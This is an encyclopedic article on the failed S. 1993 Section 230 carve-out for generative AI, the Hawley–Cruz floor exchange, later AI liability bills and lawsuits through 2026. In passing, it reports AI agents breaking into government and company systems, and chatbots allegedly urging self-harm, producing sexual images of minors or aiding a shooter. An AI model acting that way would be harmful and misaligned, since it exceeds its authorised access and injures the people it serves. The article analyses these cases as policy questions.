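Hawley's main comparison was with Johnson & Johnson, which he said stopped putting asbestos in its baby powder because people "sued the living daylights out of them". He argued that parents should be able to sue AI companies in the same way. He said Section 230 denied them that power and was a subsidy worth billions of dollars a year. His bill, he said, would break up the "Big Government-Big Tech cartel" and let companies "be liable like any other company".

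Hawley also said that every company witness he had asked at that year's Judiciary hearings had agreed that Section 230 did not cover their AI. "Well, let's put that to the test," he said. Altman had told Graham much the same in May. This was a good debating point because a company that says it doesn't have a defence can hardly complain about losing it. But it also undercut Hawley's claim that the defence kept parents out of court.

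### Cruz's objection

Cruz began by agreeing that Big Tech was harming children and censoring speech, and that Section 230 was too broad. He first objected that the Commerce Committee had held no hearing on the bill and no markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. He contrasted this with the sex-trafficking carve-out, which he had co-sponsored. That bill had 70 Senate co-sponsors and was debated extensively in committee, and only two senators voted against it.

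This was Cruz's best argument. The Judiciary subcommittee had heard testimony on the general idea but not on the bill's text, and most complaints about the text concerned a few words that a markup could have changed. Hawley did not answer the procedural objection directly.

Cruz's second objection was economic. He said that investors had put over $38 billion into American AI startups that year, more than twice as much as in the rest of the world combined and more than 14 times as much as in Chinese AI companies. He wanted to keep that lead over China and warned that many Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI heavily. But the investors do not seem to have been relying on Section 230, since the law's two authors were telling reporters that year that it did not protect chatbots.

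Cruz preferred to withdraw Section 230 protection from large technology companies when they censor. He thought that simply repealing it would lead to more censorship. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* agreed with him about repeal, because companies afraid of lawsuits would take down more posts. But it called his alternative unconstitutional, since it would pressure websites to carry speech they did not want. Cruz's proposal was also close to what Hawley had proposed in 2019. It would have done nothing for the parents in Hawley's speech, who complained about what a chatbot had said to a child.

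After Cruz objected, Hawley recalled him saying at a Judiciary Committee hearing that Congress might do best to let people sue the big technology companies instead of finding a thousand ways to regulate them. Hawley asked him why AI would be any different.

Cruz did not dispute the recollection. He said he was open to using the threat of lawsuits to restrain Big Tech, but only in a focused way. He did not think it prudent to let trial lawyers "sue the living daylights" out of the whole industry over AI. Techdirt took this to mean that Cruz would allow lawsuits against social media companies but not against an industry he wanted America to lead. That reading seems fair. Cruz never said which AI lawsuits a more targeted bill should allow, although he named harm to children as one thing he wanted liability to stop.

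Hawley replied that the bill would only put AI companies on an even footing with everyone else. He said a working person has the same standing in court as a giant corporation, but lobbyists drown that person out in the Senate. Parents who sued "may win; they may not", he said, but they would at least be heard. He also repeated his old complaint that social media companies remove conservative posts and that users cannot sue over it. The bill would have helped those users only if generative AI had been involved in the removal.

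### How much immunity there was to remove

Hawley had opened by asking whether technology companies would be the only ones on earth "absolutely immune for anything and everything they do". In an almost line-by-line response to the speech, Techdirt called this a lie and pointed out that the law protects individuals as well as companies, and only against claims over other people's speech. Techdirt's affiliated think tank, the Copia Institute, had also signed the coalition letter.

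Techdirt was right that Hawley had badly overstated the immunity. Hawley told the Senate that parents could not sue over a chatbot's words about suicide or divorce. But the chatbot had composed those words, and if Section 230 covers only other people's speech, it probably does not cover them, so parents could already sue. The Georgia radio host had already sued over AI output. So had a man who said that an AI-generated summary on Bing had confused him with someone of a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Two weeks after the floor debate, the Congressional Research Service reported that neither defendant had raised Section 230 and that no court had ruled on the question. In April 2026 the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that many chatbot cases were proceeding on theories that did not depend on Section 230 (Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026)).

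Techdirt also doubted that Hawley's examples would make good lawsuits. The journalist, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, had prodded Bing repeatedly, and its declarations came late in a very long conversation. It is hard to think of a law that a chatbot breaks by telling a man to leave his wife. Jess Miers, who had argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT, similarly argued in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) that holding a company liable is hard to justify if it built reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them.

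Techdirt argued that nobody could know whether the chatbot had driven the man to suicide, and that blaming a third party may give a suicidal person a way to punish an enemy. The first point is a reason a family might lose in court, but a weaker reason to stop the case before anyone has looked at the evidence. Techdirt also rejected the baby-powder comparison because asbestos is a poison and a chatbot's answer is speech, a difference that matters under the First Amendment.

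Cruz's warning had much the same flaw as Hawley's promise. If Section 230 did not protect AI output, trial lawyers could already sue AI companies without the bill. The bill would mostly have settled a doubt, which had some value because companies could no longer spend months arguing a defence they were likely to lose. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the defence might succeed in some cases (Gizmodo's *Should Section 230 Protect AI Companies From Being Sued Out of Existence?*). The bill would have changed the law most for websites that used AI to edit or moderate other people's posts, and neither senator mentioned them.

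### What happened to the bill

The Senate did not vote on S. 1993. Cruz objected, the presiding officer said "The objection is heard", and the request failed. Some reports suggested otherwise. A Daily Caller News Foundation headline referred to a "Landmark Vote" (Cohen (2023), in *Senate Rejects Bill Stripping Section 230 Protections for AI in Landmark Vote*), and the Tech Policy Press legislative tracker, *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), recorded that the Senate had "rejected" Hawley's motion, while still listing the bill as "introduced". The Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) correctly described the attempt as blocked. Nobody knows how many senators would have voted for the bill. Even if no Democrat planned to object, that does not mean they all supported it.

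The bill stayed in the Commerce Committee, and Hawley kept raising it. At a Judiciary subcommittee hearing in January 2024, he spoke about people who fear that someone will turn a picture of them into a damaging fake. "Go file a legal suit?" he asked, according to a press release from his office, *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans' Work Products & Images*. "Most people don't have money for that." The admission was awkward because he had told his colleagues a month earlier that ordinary people stood equal to corporations in the courtroom. Lawyers will take some injury cases for a share of the damages, but they have little reason to do so when the damages are small or hard to prove.

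At a Homeland Security Committee hearing on 17 January, Hawley asked why the most powerful companies in history should be "insulated from accountability" when their technology encouraged people to break up their marriages and kill themselves, according to his office. By April he was blaming the Senate's leaders for not bringing AI bills to the floor (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections*, 2024). He also wanted people to be able to sue companies that produce or host sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. S. 1993 would usually not have applied to companies that only hosted such material.

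The Commerce Committee never acted on the bill, and it lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

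## Later liability bills, court cases and AI populism, 2024 to 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal do not appear to have reintroduced S. 1993 in the Congress that began in January 2025. They kept sponsoring AI bills, sometimes together. Unlike S. 1993, most of these bills would create new duties for companies or new rights to sue them. None appears to have become law by the start of October 2026.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Furthest known stage |
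|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1993 (June 2023) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Remove most Section 230 defences in cases involving generative AI | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 (September 2025) | Durbin, Hawley | Treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them | Introduced |
| AI evaluation bill, S. 2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Have the Department of Energy test advanced AI | Introduced; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
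| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Ban AI companions for minors and punish some chatbot harms to children as crimes | Passed the Judiciary Committee in April 2026 |
| Sunset Section 230 Act (December 2025) | Durbin, Graham | Repeal Section 230 two years after enactment | Introduced |
| Blackburn's AI bill (2026) | Blackburn | Combine repeal, a duty of care for chatbots and several other bills | Draft |
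| AI agent hacking bill (October 2026) | Hawley, Murphy | Make developers and users liable when AI agents hack | Introduced |

### From removing a defence to creating a claim

The AI LEAD Act is the closest to what Hawley proposed to Altman in May 2023. Hawley and Durbin introduced it on 30 September 2025, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), a press release from Hawley's office. It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims, as customers injured by defective goods can. Hawley had compared AI with baby powder in 2023. This time he compared it with a toy car that breaks and injures a child, and asked why parents should not be able to sue over AI in the same way.

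The AI LEAD Act would give plaintiffs a new claim, which S. 1993 did not. The sponsors' press releases mention no exception to Section 230, so a company could perhaps still try that defence, though it would probably be weak. Quinn Emanuel found that courts were more willing to hear claims about a product's design than claims about what someone published on it.

Few outside groups had endorsed S. 1993, but the AI LEAD Act had twelve endorsements the day it was introduced, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Supporters included parents' groups, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and an AI company, Bria AI. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers who would have more cases to bring under the bill, also endorsed it. Durbin had previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents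 testified that chatbots had harmed their children.

The GUARD Act relies on rules and prosecutions more than on private lawsuits. It would bar companies from offering minors AI companions (chatbots that simulate a relationship) and would require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others. Prosecutors would not need an exception like the one in S. 1993, because Section 230 already provides no defence against federal criminal charges.

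Hawley's office reported in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Judiciary Committee passed the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026. Cruz sits on that committee, and the bill is much closer to the targeted approach he asked for in 2023 than S. 1993 was.

The Sunset Section 230 Act would repeal Section 230, including the good-faith moderation protection that S. 1993 had kept. Ten senators, five from each party, sponsored it, according to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Senator Durbin's office. They included Hawley and Blumenthal, who had sponsored S. 1993 two years earlier, when critics called that bill "tantamount to a full repeal".

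Blumenthal described the bill as a way to make companies bargain: "either negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever." Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, supported it because she thought companies used Section 230 to "censor conservative voices". The sponsors proposed to repeal Section 230 first and settle its replacement later, which postponed the old disagreement about whether platforms remove too much content.

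Cruz, by then chair of the Commerce Committee, told its March 2026 hearing that repeal would lead to more censorship. Lima-Strong noted that Cruz had once called for repeal himself. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, the committee's senior Democrat, called it "preposterous" to treat the law as untouchable, and he had his own bill to amend it. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute suggested that companies should keep the protection only if they met standards for privacy, transparency and interoperability, the last of which would let users take their data and contacts to another service. Lima-Strong saw little sign of agreement on any change.

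Blackburn combined several of these ideas in one long draft, whose full name forms the acronym "TRUMP AMERICA AI". The draft would repeal Section 230, and it includes a version of the GUARD Act and a product liability title much like the AI LEAD Act. It would also impose a duty of care on chatbot developers, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harms to which their design contributed. The Federal Trade Commission would write the minimum safeguards and enforce them alongside state attorneys general.

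Blackburn's draft defines a chatbot more carefully than S. 1993 defined generative AI. Its definition covers services that accept open-ended input and produce new content, and excludes those that give only limited replies for a narrow purpose. Most spellcheckers would probably fall outside it. But the same draft would repeal Section 230 for everyone, including websites with user comments.

In the newest bill, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed civil and criminal liability for developers and operators of AI agents that hack (Edward Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). AI companies had recently disclosed that some of their agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into government and company systems. Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to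 Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Section 230 has little to do with such cases because it protects publishing someone else's words, not breaking into computers.

At a hearing on 30 September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that state injury law could already apply to some of these incidents. He warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for people, and recommended strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault. Hawley's milder proposal required proof of recklessness. Recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary negligence, so the new civil claim might add little for a victim who could already sue for negligence.

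### What the courts have and have not decided

While these bills were pending, people sued AI companies. No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own output. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* still called this an issue of first impression. A lawyer for Robby Starbuck, an activist who is suing Google over its AI, also wrote in the Daily Journal article *Defamation by chatbot* that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to such output. One reason the question remains open is that several defendants have relied on other defenses.

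The Georgia radio host, Mark Walters, lost his libel case against OpenAI in May 2025. Quinn Emanuel explains that the court found no reasonable person would have taken ChatGPT's output as fact, given its warnings, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it had been neither negligent nor malicious. S. 1993 would not have changed the result, because OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law. But OpenAI took almost two years to win, a delay that a successful Section 230 defence is supposed to prevent.

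*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is much closer to what Hawley had described on the Senate floor. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for customisable AI characters, and his mother sued. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims against the company and Google go ahead without deciding whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Character.AI had relied on the First Amendment and, Fortune (2025) reported, had not claimed Section 230 protection. A parent could therefore get past the first stage of a lawsuit without S. 1993.

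In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager, blames ChatGPT for his suicide. OpenAI reportedly listed Section 230 among its defences, despite Altman's answer to Graham in 2023, but no ruling on it is known. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that the law does not apply because "OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". If a judge agrees, the ruling will settle for that court whether Section 230 protects ChatGPT's output, which S. 1993's sponsors failed to settle through legislation.

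Starbuck's case is a good test of Jeff Kosseff's question about how anyone could prove that an AI program acted with actual malice. Starbuck says that Google's AI tools invented sexual assault allegations, a criminal record and an ex-wife. He says he first complained to Google in December 2023 and that the false statements continued into October 2025. He is trying to show what Google's employees knew, so that he does not have to prove the software's state of mind.

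In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case because Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to others or actual malice. It did not raise Section 230 as a ground for dismissal. Judge Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments on 24 July. Starbuck's victory is modest, since a claim in Delaware survives a motion to dismiss if success is conceivable, and the judge took no position on how defamation law should treat AI. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, thought that Section 230 would not have helped Google.

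States have also started to sue. Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm in January 2026, against Character.AI (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). Florida later sued OpenAI and Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), Clay Calvert thought Florida's complaint would probably give other plaintiffs a playbook and show legislators what they might ban, even if the state lost.

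In another Florida case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI answered that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also seems to have raised a First Amendment defense, which the widow disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI could have made these arguments under S. 1993 too.

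Lawsuits over AI-generated images may be the clearest test of Section 230. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Amy Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expected the case to test how far the law goes. In such a case, a user supplies the photograph and the request, but Grok generates the unlawful content. In the coalition's 2023 letter, by contrast, the musician wrote all the libellous words himself and used AI only to sing them.

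Courts have ruled on websites that use generative AI alongside other people's posts. According to Crowell & Moring, a federal court in northern California held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a site did not lose its Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate content. S. 1993 would have removed the publisher protection in such cases.

In March 2026 another judge of the same court, Richard Seeborg, reached a different result in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about advertisements that Meta's AI had helped to write. Scammers had used the AI tool to promote worthless Chinese shares on Facebook and Instagram. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the wording that the tool added was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' own advertisements.

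The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost in June without reaching trial, even though they had defeated Meta's claim to Section 230 immunity. They had done so by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, but that turned their case into one about securities fraud, and federal law bars such suits under state law. The law professor Eric Goldman calls this a "switcheroo" in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). A second judge followed Seeborg in two similar cases in July.

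Seeborg's distinction is more precise than the one in S. 1993. He considered whether the AI had helped create the part that did the harm, while the bill's test was only whether the conduct behind the claim involved AI. But other judges do not have to follow these decisions, which came from trial judges in one district. Appeals courts also disagree about whether Section 230 protects older recommendation algorithms. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and nearby states, let a claim over TikTok's video feed proceed in 2024, while a New York appeals court ruled in 2025 that such algorithms were protected.

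### Early dismissal after *California v. Meta*

On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit made Section 230 less useful to all online services, whether or not they use AI. In *California v. Meta*, Meta sought to have claims against it dismissed under Section 230, and appealed when the trial judge refused. Defendants must normally wait until a case ends to appeal. Courts make an exception for some immunities from being sued, because an appeal after the trial comes too late to spare the defendant the trial. Three judges held that Section 230 does not qualify for this exception because it protects a company from liability, not from the lawsuit itself.

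A website can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case at the start. If the bookkeeper sues a site over a libel that a user wrote unaided, and the judge applies Section 230 correctly, the case ends there and costs the site no more than before. If the judge gets it wrong, the site may have to hand over documents, question witnesses and go through a trial before an appeals court can correct the mistake. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026), Sophia Cope argued that Meta can afford this but smaller services can't, and that services will remove more of what users write to avoid the risk.

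The ruling leaves correct early dismissals alone, so Mike Masnick of Techdirt overstated its effect when he wrote that the court had removed "the part that actually mattered". It could still matter a good deal in new areas such as generative AI, where trial judges have few precedents and are more likely to make mistakes. A company with a doubtful Section 230 defence also has less reason to spend money on it if it cannot immediately appeal a refusal to dismiss the case. S. 1993 would have removed most of the defence in generative AI cases. The Ninth Circuit removed only the early appeal, but its ruling covers all Section 230 cases in the federal courts of California, where many of the largest technology companies have their headquarters, and other western states.

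### How far the campaign was populist

AI populism sets ordinary people against large AI companies and the officials said to protect those companies. Hawley fits this description well. In 2023 he attacked a "cartel" of government and technology companies, and at the September 2026 hearing he spoke of AI agents that might "shut down a bank so that folks can't get their money". In both years he wanted AI makers to pay for the harm AI does, as the makers of any other product would.

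Blumenthal makes the same comparison with other industries and shares the concern for parents, but he has always been more willing than Hawley to rely on government. Hawley distrusts regulators but has still proposed new work for them. S. 2938, his bill with Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control and damage to "economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The focus on workers and competition is populist, but officials and technical experts would judge the dangers.

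There is a good case against the populist label. The Transparency Coalition, which supports the AI LEAD Act, pointed out that American product liability and consumer protection laws go back more than 120 years. Ohm praised the common law for being flexible enough to deal with new technology. On this view, letting people sue over a dangerous chatbot is a fairly conservative idea that requires no hostility to elites. "Conservative" describes the AI LEAD Act better than Hawley's speeches about it, and it describes the repeal of Section 230 least well, since repeal would also expose small websites that have nothing to do with AI to lawsuits.

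Not all populists agree with Hawley. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". On 29 September the two men met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Hawley held his hearing the next day. He had invited Altman, who declined, and OpenAI said the invitation had come only the Friday before.

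Roll Call found that most of the Republicans on Hawley's own subcommittee were closer to Trump. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, which had also been one of Cruz's reasons for blocking S. 1993. Ashley Moody of Florida, a sponsor of the Sunset Act, asked about fraud and harm to children. The Democrats mostly wanted mandatory safety standards, so they agreed with Hawley that voluntary promises were not enough, but they trusted regulators more than he had in 2023.

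Outside Congress, both sides have support from left and right. The American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Prosperity had opposed S. 1993 together. The February 2026 letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published had thirty signatories, including the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies as well as Common Cause, Public Citizen and Oxfam America. The signatories did not ask for repeal of Section 230 and conceded that it had been important to the early internet.

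By September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal had also made a different argument, in a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public systems and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence. Solender saw the letter as part of a wider rush of bipartisan proposals and noted that Congress tends to cooperate across party lines after a crisis. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections.
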